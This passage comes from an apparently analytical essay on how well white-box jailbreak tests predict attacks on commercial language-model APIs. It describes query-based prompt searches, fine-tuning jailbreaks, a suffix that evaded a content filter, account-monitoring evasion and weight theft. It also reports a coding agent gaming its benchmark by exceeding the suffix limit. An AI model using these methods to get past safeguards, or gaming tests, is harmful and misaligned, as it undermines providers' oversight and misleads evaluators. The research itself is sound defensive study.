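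We can't safely assume that condition holds for GCG. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the tokens GCG proposes using the gradient with random ones, the attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 33% of the time in two settings, compared with 25% for the original. The random version still used the model's probabilities to decide which tokens to keep, but the gradient seems to have added nothing. In their main experiment, a search that only sent queries to the target did even better. So a company that runs GCG on its own model and finds no failures has ruled out fewer vulnerabilities than one would expect from its level of access.

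None of the transfer experiments described here compared how well models resist tampering with how well they resist transferred prompts. To test for a relationship, researchers could measure how much steering or fine-tuning each model in a varied set withstands, then send all of them the same prompts, built on surrogate models outside the set. White-box tests would be useful for forecasting transfer if the models that gave way to mild tampering were also the ones the prompts broke, even after accounting for their type of training and their resistance to ordinary jailbreaks.

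## Tests on live APIs without the weights

An attacker without a good surrogate model can still search for attacks by sending prompts to the target and observing its replies. The results affect how a company should interpret its own white-box tests. A white-box failure was an early warning if customers can get the same harmful replies by another route, but probably a false alarm for the API if skilled outsiders keep trying and never get them. Which of these applies depends on the kind of attack and on what the provider lets customers see and submit. Providers have changed these terms several times since 2023.

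### Searching by trial and error

GCG needs the target's weights only to shortlist changes to the prompt, because anyone who can query the model can test the shortlisted prompts. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) used a small open model to shortlist changes and queried the closed target to test them. They also built a version without the open model, which tries random changes and keeps those that help.

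A search for a prompt that overcomes a model's refusal needs a score to tell whether each change helped, and token probabilities can serve as that score. Suppose a rewording raises the chance of an agreeable opening from one in a million to one in 100,000. A customer who sees only text gets refusals either way and would need hundreds of thousands of replies to detect the change. One who can read the probability of that opening sees the tenfold increase immediately. These searches move a model from refusal to compliance through many small gains, most of which never show in the text.

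Hayase and colleagues attacked a live OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, to make it output 574 harmful sentences word for word. They succeeded on 79.6% of the sentences for at most 10 cents each and on 86% for at most 20 cents, and the whole run cost $80. In their tests on open models, suffixes built on one Vicuna model and transferred to another never produced the exact sentence, but querying the target model as well raised success to 39%.

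The search started from a prompt that repeated the target sentence, which made the task easier than it sounds. That prompt alone was enough for 28% of the sentences. When Hayase and colleagues started from random text, they succeeded on only 2 of 20 sentences. As in Mishra and colleagues' copying example, the attacker learned nothing new, because the model returned harmful text that the attacker had supplied. Exact control matters more when other software acts on the output, for instance by running a command in it.

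*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, January 2026) introduces RAILS, a method aimed at ordinary harmful requests instead. RAILS builds on a random search like the one above. The table gives its best success rates, in percent, next to the paper's figures for other methods, which come from earlier papers. PRS is another random search, which works inside a long handwritten template. TAP, like PAIR, has a second language model write and revise the prompt.

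| Method | What it needs from the target | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 43.9 | 9.0 | 90.2 |
| RAILS | Token probabilities | 90.2 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| PRS | Token probabilities | 82.0 | 95.0 | 82.9 |
| BEAST | Token probabilities | 0.0 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| PAIR | Text of replies | 9.8 | 24.4 | 63.4 |
| TAP | Text of replies | 7.3 | 2.4 | 65.0 |

RAILS scored 90.2% on Llama 2 against 43.9% for GCG, but the comparison was unequal because RAILS could submit up to 20 prompts per request. When Nurlanov and colleagues gave both methods the same suffix length and 250,000 evaluations each, RAILS reached 80% and GCG 45%. Random search without their additions reached 42%.

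Most of RAILS's improvement came from how it selects the final prompt. GCG keeps the text that makes an agreeable opening most likely, but the model may still refuse a few words later. RAILS keeps a varied sample of the prompts it has tried and uses a classifier to find the ones that produced a fully harmful reply. Even with a single final prompt per request, it reached 78%. GCG could use the same selection step and would probably improve too. RAILS's own percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 requests, so a gap of two or three points may be a single request.

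The comparison does show that gradients add little to this kind of search. On Vicuna, Hayase and colleagues' improved search needed about half as many queries as the original GCG when it used gradients, and still outperformed the original by about 30% without them. Hofer and colleagues' finding that random tokens did no worse than GCG's own also supports this. A company therefore can't dismiss a gradient-guided prompt attack because its customers lack gradients, at least if its API returns token probabilities.

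Attackers without access to probabilities are worse off but can still succeed. PAIR and TAP did badly on the Llama models in the table. But in a larger comparison on newer open models, Hong and colleagues found attacks that need only an ordinary API and do about as well as white-box ones.

### Which probabilities current APIs return

OpenAI has gradually narrowed this channel. Around September 2023, according to Hayase and colleagues, it stopped reporting probabilities for prompt tokens, which customers had been able to use to score a chosen reply directly. Customers could still see the five most likely tokens at each output position and raise or lower the chance of any token. Hayase and colleagues combined these features to recover the probabilities they needed. OpenAI blocked that combination in March 2024, but a slower workaround, which cost much more per query, still existed that May.

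OpenAI's API still offers log-probabilities as an optional output, according to its 2026 reference, *Create a model response*. Whether a customer gets them depends on the model and its settings. A developer's forum post, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the API's error message for the GPT-5 series, which says that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through a problem before they answer. Another post, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says this has been so since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. But *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes a developer who switched reasoning off in January 2026 and still received log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Google's API reported that it would not return them for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though that model is now old.

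These are users' reports, and a provider can change the setting at any time. If the reports are right, an outsider can't run RAILS or Hayase and colleagues' method directly on a reasoning model from OpenAI. Nurlanov and colleagues attacked closed models only by transferring attacks from other models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists retirement dates for both of the OpenAI systems that Hayase and colleagues attacked, October 2025 for the content filter and September 2026 for the language model.

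If the company turned on token probabilities in its API, customers could reach a failure that a white-box tester finds with GCG today. If the company later turned them off, the failure could move out of reach again, even with no change to the model.

### Fine-tuning as a service

Fine-tuning services are the main way outsiders can tamper with a closed model. OpenAI opened one for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. The customer controls only the training examples, and the provider can screen them, choose how to train, and test the new model before the customer can use it. Even so, Li, Wang and Li (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks Under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* that they got harmful fine-tuning past OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with success rates above 97%.

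For those two models, white-box fine-tuning tests were an early warning, because paying customers could cause the same failures that researchers had already produced by retraining open models.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

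When OpenAI announced the closure, it did not offer fine-tuning for its newest models. A user noted at the time in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that ordinary fine-tuning covered only versions of GPT-4.1, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning only o4-mini. So OpenAI's self-serve customers cannot currently cause a fine-tuning failure that was found internally on a GPT-6 model. Another company's customers might be able to cause such a failure if they can fine-tune the affected model.

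### Images as a continuous channel

Image inputs also make the distinction between API access and activation access less clear, because images reach the language model as vectors. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, warned that this could give outsiders some of the capabilities of an activation attack. He raised the same concern about retrieval systems that feed documents to the model as vectors instead of words.

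Fort measured how much power that is. He altered the activations of the first $a$ tokens of a text, just after the embedding layer, and counted how many of the following tokens he could dictate exactly. The maximum grew in proportion,

$$t_{\max}=\kappa a,$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the model and is larger in models with wider activations. In a model with 70 million parameters, control of one token's activations dictated about 24 tokens of output. When Fort could only swap input tokens for others, he needed about 8 of them to dictate a single output token. Per token, then, activations gave him nearly 200 times as much control.

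Most of that advantage comes from an activation vector carrying more information than a token. The vector holds hundreds of numbers, while a token is one choice from about 50,000. When Fort counted bits instead of tokens, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other. If the same holds in large models, a couple of hundred well-chosen tokens might have the same effect as altering one activation vector, and any modern API accepts far longer prompts. Those tokens would be much harder to find than the vector, because the attacker would have to search through discrete text. Fort's largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and he tested control over the model's exact wording, not whether the attacks could get past safety training.

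OpenAI's API accepts text, images and files. According to its documentation, file search returns text from the files, which suggests that retrieved documents reach the model as text. Images are therefore the more likely continuous channel, but this channel gives an attacker less control than the one Fort used, because a customer chooses only the pixels and an encoder converts them into vectors. The customer also has no access to gradients, so they have to develop the image on a surrogate model, which mostly failed for Schaeffer and colleagues, or through repeated queries.

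Older research on image classifiers shows that query-based attacks can be much less effective against a real service than in published tests. Researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, traced part of that success to mistakes in the tests. Researchers had run the attacks on local models and altered each image after resizing it for the network. An attacker using an API has to alter the original image, which is usually larger and so has far more pixels to search over. Compression then removes some of the changes before the image reaches the service. Some of the research code had also sent pixel values that no image file can contain.

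Wu and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 images, both on a local model and through a server that received and resized encoded images as a commercial service would. Two of the attacks succeeded much less often through the server. The third succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting. The server appears to have been their own open-source imitation of a cloud service, so the drop came from image handling alone, without account limits or monitoring.

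An attacker needs little time or money to query an API. Wu and colleagues say a typical API replies in half a second to two seconds, so 1,000 queries sent one after another take 8 to 33 minutes. They cost about a dollar, and an attacker can send them in parallel to save time.

Their result also doesn't mean that live image services are safe. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports a successful attack on Google Cloud Vision, and *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) used surrogate models to reduce the number of queries needed for one to about 500. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), researchers evaded the image detectors of major cloud platforms with success rates approaching 100%. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that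 random noise, which requires no search, made Google's image search return "flesh" for a photograph of a cat. These services may have changed since then. Still, the published results suggest that a sophisticated attack can become less effective against a real service while a crude one succeeds, and testing the model alone would not have shown which attacks would work.

### Filters, monitoring and bans

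Xin and colleagues found that filters can stop most attacks that work on a language model alone. Account monitoring is a particular problem for query-based searches because almost all of their queries are failed attempts.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each query carries a chance $b$ that the operator notices and closes the account, independently of the others. The account then survives $n$ queries with probability

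$$(1-b)^n.$$

Hayase and colleagues' figures imply roughly 640 candidate prompts per target on GPT-3.5. If each query has a probability $b$ of getting the account closed, an account survives that many queries 53% of the time when $b$ is one in a thousand, and 0.2% of the time when $b$ is one in a hundred. RAILS's 250,000 evaluations would get an account closed 92% of the time even if $b$ were only one in 100,000. These values of $b$ are invented, real detection is not independent from one query to the next, and a banned attacker can open another account. But a search that costs cents can still be impractical on a monitored service. Monitoring is much less effective against transfer attacks, because a prompt built on a surrogate needs only a few queries to the target.

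The queries are also easy to detect. Hayase and colleagues concede that a filter for improbable text would catch their prompts because they contain so many random-looking tokens. They suggest a later version might avoid this.

Content filters are also models, and outsiders can search for inputs that evade them. Hayase and colleagues found a 20-token suffix that left 99.2% of harmful sentences unflagged by text-moderation-007, then OpenAI's most robust content filter. Without the suffix, about 34% went unflagged, so it added around 65 percentage points. The search took 2,000 requests, which were free. It was unusually easy because the service scored up to 32 texts per request and returned the scores as numbers. A filter that only blocks or passes a message gives an attacker much less information. They also tested the filter alone, whereas in a full system the same suffix would have to leave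 the model willing to answer.

Operators can also control who can query a model at all. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 directs developers to safety identifiers, which distinguish one end user of an application from another. GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026, is open only to organisations the company has approved. Outsiders may be unable to make even one attempt on such a model, whatever a search on the bare model finds.

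Turning a bare-model result into an estimate for the API requires knowing the chance of detection, which the operator is best placed to measure. The operator could have testers run these searches from ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who monitor accounts, and record how many queries each account made before someone closed it.

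## Observed attackers and surveys of practitioners

A search that would work on a live API is a threat only if attackers would choose to run it. Critics of white-box research argue that real attackers use easier methods, and that researchers have therefore been defending models against attackers no one has observed. Critics developed this argument for image classifiers, spam filters and phishing detectors, before chat models were common, and only some of it applies to chat models.

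### Threat models without an attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences against tiny changes to an image's pixels studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern, even though such changes were treated as a security threat. In the usual set-up, the attacker is given an image and may alter it only slightly, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice.

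Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what the attacker wants, what they know, which inputs they can submit, and whether attacker or defender moves first. They also asked them to justify each set of rules with at least one realistic situation. One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the changes don't have to be invisible because viewers will put up with them.

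Gilmer and colleagues accept full knowledge of the model, including its gradients, as one possible assumption. They object mainly to unrealistic limits on what the attacker may submit. Steering has the opposite problem when researchers use it to study an API, because it gives the attacker a power that customers lack. Gilmer and colleagues also exempt research with aims other than security from their criticism. That exemption covers latent adversarial training, since Casper and colleagues said they weren't defending against anyone who could reach the activations. It would not cover a paper that presents a steering success rate as a measure of danger from the public.

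### Spam, phishing and a contest

The argument takes its name from a slogan in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). Several of the researchers worked in industry, including at Meta and Norton. The paper grew out of a research seminar that July, where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They also examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on screenshots of pages. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked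 through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

The tricks on those 100 pages were crude. Phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers had used similar tricks for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

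The sample is a poor place to look for sophisticated attacks, though. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never reach the analysts. The researchers also picked out suspicious pages by eye, which works for a blurred logo but not for pixel changes designed to be invisible. Even if they could have recognised every gradient-based attack and found none among the 100 pages, the true share among such pages could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the use of gradients, and that only the attacker could say for certain. When they presented the work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their slides.

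Their account of Facebook's spam defences explains why an attacker might not try. A spam post has to get past checks for automated behaviour, for fake or stolen accounts and for unusual activity before it reaches the classifiers that examine its content. Most research papers attack only those classifiers. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check stopped them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An API for a language model has similar layers but gives the attacker much better feedback, because a customer who sends a jailbreak can read the reply.

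The remaining case is a 2021 contest in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a person but got past seven detectors, each of which returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Two scientists from Kaspersky, a security company, used the fewest queries and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Both teams relied on knowledge of how web pages work. The Kaspersky team had planned to build a copy of the detectors but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries. The contest ranked teams partly by query count, so the team's choice reflects the rules as well as what attackers prefer.

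### Why the cheaper attack wins

Apruzzese and colleagues explain all this by cost. If one attempt with a given method costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, then one success costs about

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

on average, and a sensible attacker picks the method for which this is lowest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handwritten prompt costs $1 of somebody's time and works 20% of the time, while a gradient-guided prompt costs $50 and works 50% of the time. A success costs $5 by hand and $100 with gradients, so nobody computes gradients. If better safety training then cuts the success of handwritten prompts to 0.5%, a success by hand costs $200, and gradients become the cheaper choice without having improved at all.

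Gradient attacks are therefore absent from past records partly because the defences were weak. We can learn little from records of attacks on a poorly defended product about what attackers would do once its developer had blocked the easier attacks. The records are more useful to a developer deciding what to fix first, which is closer to what Apruzzese and colleagues recommend. They accept that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and ask companies to weigh how likely and how harmful an attack is against the cost of stopping it.

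People still make the argument in other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that detects network intrusions. It points out that outsiders can't access the model's gradients, that such systems aren't designed to answer their queries, and that simple blind changes to network traffic are easier to make. The point about queries doesn't apply to language models behind an API, since companies build APIs to answer queries.

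*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a reply to the slogan. Its GCG-style attack uses gradients to choose which changes to try, but an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. On this view, the white-box attack stands in for a cruder search that finds similar inputs. Hofer and colleagues found that random tokens did no worse than GCG's own, which suggests the same is true for prompts. The reply only covers attacks that end up as ordinary input, so it doesn't support the claim that steering is realistic.

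### Jailbreaks that people write by hand

For language models, critics now focus less on the use of gradients and more on the attacks that researchers neglect. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people can write attacks on chat models much more easily than attacks on image classifiers. According to its abstract, worst-case attackers with advanced optimisation methods deserve some study but take up a disproportionate share of research, while researchers have mostly ignored attacks that take several turns of conversation.

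The abstract gives no counts, and the balance varies by source. Most of the attacks in Hong and colleagues' benchmark need only an API. But the point about conversations fits Che and colleagues' results, in which tampering did not generally beat Cascade, their one conversational attack. If real attackers use conversations, the conservative estimate that tampering provides is least dependable for the attacks a company most needs it to cover.

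The talk also criticises what researchers count as success. Companies have moved away from judgmental refusals, so a model may now answer a question that an older benchmark expects it to decline. A tester would record this as a jailbreak even though the company permits the answer. This inflates both white-box and black-box success rates, and doesn't by itself favour either side.

### What outsiders can reach

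Records of attacks include only those that someone noticed, so another approach is to ask people who build AI systems what an outsider could do to those systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They recruited through social media, personal contacts, LinkedIn messages and Slack groups for AI practitioners. They did not pay respondents, and they excluded people who said they only used tools such as ChatGPT. Just over half of the respondents had models in production, most worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and 70 left some questions unanswered.

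The most common arrangement, which 32.8% of respondents reported, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but not access the model or its training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing outputs. Only 7.7% said the model itself was publicly available. Combining these answers, Grosse and colleagues found that 4.1% of respondents described a system open to white-box evasion, which requires both access to the model and the ability to submit inputs, while 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion.

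They then compared the number of queries respondents allowed with the number published attacks need. In the evasion papers, the attacker tries to make a model misclassify an input. In the model-stealing papers, the attacker tries to copy a model by studying its answers, and the copy could serve as a surrogate.

| Queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
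|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice, because the attacks in most papers need a number of queries that few respondents chose as their limit. But an attack that needs 500 queries can also be run against a system that allows unlimited queries. Of the respondents who allowed any queries, about 65% allowed at least 100. The mismatch is much smaller for systems that resemble a public API than for systems that accept no queries or only a handful.

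The survey measures how common each kind of access is, not how much harm it could lead to. A single language model can serve millions of people, while a respondent's model might forecast demand for one warehouse. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of no more than about 1,000 features, so the typical system in the sample was very different from a chat model. The 4.1% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an attacker has white-box access to a model behind a commercial API.

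Two of the survey's findings matter more for chat models than its headline figures. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned other people's models. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it to develop prompts, which are most likely to transfer when the two models are this closely related. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no significant correlation with how much access they gave outsiders, which suggests that companies set access levels for other reasons. A company could therefore give outsiders a new form of access to meet a business need without anyone treating it as a security decision.

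Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask in their survey whether systems withheld confidence scores, the equivalent of token probabilities, but dropped the question after trials because it was too specific for such a varied group. They also warn that they measured only the access routes practitioners knew about, so the real exposure may be greater.

### What a record of attacks leaves out

Reports from security companies describe how criminals use AI but only partly show how they get past its safeguards. Jia, writing for the security company ReliaQuest, says that attackers mostly add AI to their existing workflows to save time and make their work more convincing. In some campaigns, attackers used it to help produce phishing pages and polished support messages. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' picture of attackers who prefer whatever already works. But many of these cases need no jailbreak,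 since a model will write a polite support message for anyone who asks, so they can't show which kind of jailbreak attackers prefer.

An attacker who does need a model to do something forbidden has roughly four routes, and each leaves different evidence with the API provider.

| Route | What the company can see | Likely error in a published record |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | The whole conversation, tied to an account | Too prominent, because it is the easiest to find and explain |
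| Stolen account | The conversation, under an innocent customer's name | Blamed on the customer, or missed among normal traffic |
| Modified open-weight model | Nothing | Missing, unless someone seizes or analyses the attacker's tools |
| Optimised prompt | The final prompt, and any failed attempts sent to the API | Gibberish stands out, but a fluent prompt looks handwritten |

A count of cases from the company's own logs would therefore overrepresent plain prompting even if attackers used all four routes equally. The bias is worst for modified open-weight models, because attackers do that work entirely on their own machines. They also do most of the search for a transfer attack there.

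Choices about publication add another layer. A company has good reasons to describe an account it caught and closed, and fewer reasons to describe an attack it can't yet stop. A skilled state attacker may never appear in either group, and one who had stolen the weights would have no need to touch the API at all. If the company detects a share $d_g$ of optimised attacks and a share $d_s$ of simple ones, the ratio of the two in its records is

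$$\frac{n_g\,d_g}{n_s\,d_s},$$

where $n_g$ and $n_s$ are the true numbers. The records alone can't separate a small $n_g$ from a small $d_g$. They are good evidence that simple attacks are common, and weak evidence that optimised ones are rare.

A covert test of the company's monitoring could provide evidence against the existence of undetected attackers. If staff caught most of the optimised prompts in the test and still found none from outsiders, the absence of recorded attacks would be much stronger evidence that outsiders rarely use such prompts. Without such a test, sceptics can fairly object that no record could count against the claim that attackers go undetected.

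### Agents that write the attack code

Part of the older argument was that sophisticated attacks take skilled labour. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the optimisation behind an adversarial example takes little work compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature. AI agents that write and run code could reduce that engineering work.

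*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences for image classifiers. The benchmark includes 51 real implementations from research code and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The agent had to write a program that altered 1,000 images within a fixed limit, and it succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real defences and 54% of the teaching versions. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions but did worse on the real ones (the paper gives both 13% and 17%).

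Most of the failures came from engineering problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and could compute gradients through 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain. The agent never found the repair for defences with obfuscated gradients. But an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and all of these models are now well behind the best available.

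By 2026, coding agents were improving attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents 33 existing methods, a scoring script and a computing cluster, and had them repeatedly propose, test and revise new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful request to make the model skip its reasoning and pass the message. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents hadn't seen, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time and the best new one 80%. Each attack was limited to $3\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, which would take one data-centre chip about 12 minutes at a plausible rate of $4\times10^{14}$ a second.

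In another experiment, the agents developed attack methods by forcing three small models to output random tokens. The resulting methods were then used for prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it to resist them. The best methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. The search algorithm carried over to the new model, but it still had to compute that model's gradients to find each suffix, so this was not a transfer attack.

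The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss (lower is better) of 0.12 when it started with the full library of methods and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Most of its progress came from combining and tuning known methods. After running out of real improvements, it gamed the test by lengthening the suffix past the limit, searching over random seeds and starting from its previous best answer. These tricks did not help on unseen requests, so they were useless for research, but an attacker who only wants an answer to one request would have no reason to avoid them.

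Anyone with a coding agent and rented hardware now needs much less skill to develop these attacks. A company can't reverse this by monitoring its own agents, because Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights, devised methods about as good as Claude's. Attackers still need the same access to the target, however. *Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited because the methods need the target's gradients, and it did not test whether the resulting text works on closed models. An important exception is a company that puts a filter with public weights in front of its private model. Outsiders can then compute the filter's gradients, although their text would still have to get a useful answer out of the private model.

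Automation also makes simple attacks easier. *AutoRISE* (2026) has a coding agent rewrite a program that generates jailbreaks, run it against target models and keep the changes that score better with a panel of three judges. The agent learns from the judges' reasons and from how often each technique works, so it needs only the target models' replies to improve. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies this kind of automated research to agents already in production. If agents reduce the effort of plain-language jailbreaks as much as they reduce the effort of gradient attacks, the difference in effort that led attackers to guess would stay roughly the same. Someone with only an API account would still have good reason to start with plain-language prompts and use an agent to write thousands of them.

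## Theft, leaks and open release of weights

An outsider who obtains a model's weights can do everything a white-box tester can. Advocates of white-box testing therefore say that a company should test its API model as if the public could already download it, since that might one day be true. The strength of this argument depends on how often weights get out, and on what someone could do with them that they couldn't already do with models whose weights are public.

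### The record of exposure

| Date | Case | What outsiders obtained | Complete weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Someone posts Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers | Weights | Yes |
| January 2024 | Someone posts an older Mistral model, which early customers had received | Weights | Yes, at reduced precision |
| March 2024 | xAI publishes Grok-1, about four months after launching the chatbot | Weights of the base model | Yes |
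| August 2025 | xAI publishes Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year | Weights | Yes |
| March 2026 | Anthropic misconfigures its content management system | Nearly 3,000 internal documents | No |
| April 2026 | A private group reportedly uses Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview | Use of the model | No |
| July 2026 | Intruders enter Hugging Face, which hosts public models | Internal datasets and credentials | No sign of it |
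| September 2026 | OpenAI finds a recording device in a conference room | Possibly conversations | No sign of it |
| October 2026 | Intruders enter Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies | Customers' secrets, datasets and some weights | Incomplete |

Neither of the two leaks described above required breaking into an API provider. Meta had sent copies of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and the files were on a public file-sharing network about a week after the announcement. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed his company's leak on an employee of an early customer. A company that never gives out copies avoids this risk, but its own staff or suppliers could still leak the weights.

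xAI's releases fit the claim about tomorrow's downloadable model best. It sold Grok to subscribers, and later through an API, before publishing the weights, and Elon Musk said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. But the Grok-1 file held the base model, from before xAI had trained it for dialogue. A measurement of how easily steering broke the chatbot's refusals would have been irrelevant to people who downloaded that file, since it contained no chatbot training to break. OpenAI took a different course in 2025, when it built two open-weight models called gpt-oss for release and kept the models it sold through its API private.

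Of the incidents in the table, the Fireworks breach comes closest to a theft of private weights. In early October, Fireworks reported no evidence that intruders had reached customers' models. A month later it said they had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the phrase as "incomplete models". That could mean parts of finished models or whole models that were still in training, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, takes it to mean unfinished models. Fireworks mainly serves open models, so many of its customers' private models probably began as public ones. A thief who took such a model would gain only the customer's changes, because the original was already available to download.

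The revision is also a reason to treat early statements with some caution. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the employee accused of planting the recorder had taken model weights, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). That may well remain true, but the FBI was still investigating at the time.

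None of the nine cases is a known theft of the complete weights of a leading model available only through an API. That record is too short to show that the risk is small. Five leading developers over four years make 20 company-years, and no thefts in that time is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 14% a year for each company. The calculation assumes that every theft becomes public, but a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

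### Stolen access is still black-box access

Most of the 2026 cases involved something other than weights. Fireworks linked its intrusion to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials for a language model and resell access to it. Google's investigators describe victims who incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Buyers still only send text and read replies, so a company should judge its exposure to them by its prompt-based tests.

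People who use stolen access differ from ordinary customers in some respects. A ban falls on the victim's account, so the attacker risks less in a long search by trial and error. Stolen access can also reach models that the public can't use. 24tv.ua's *Скандал вокруг Anthropic* relays a Bloomberg report that members of an online group began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted programme. They reportedly worked out where the model was hosted by combining data leaked from a start-up with one member's access through an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. If the report is right, restricting the model to approved customers failed almost at once, but the group did not get the weights and, like any customer, could not have exploited a steering failure in Mythos.

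Stolen credentials can lead to weights if they open the right storage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders reached several credentials used by its services, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Documents and overheard conversations are a less direct route to weights. Files that Anthropic exposed described Mythos before its release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Such information can't be run as a model, but it might help a rival train its own or help a thief decide where to look.

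### How hard the weights are to steal

The standard account of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), published by RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 methods in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials or getting round access controls. Others involve entering the building, tampering with a supplier's hardware or software, or bribing and threatening staff. Only one group is specific to AI, and it includes copying a model by querying it. Safety tests of a model's behaviour are irrelevant to most of these methods.

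RAND then defines five security levels by the attacker that each should probably be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking units |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

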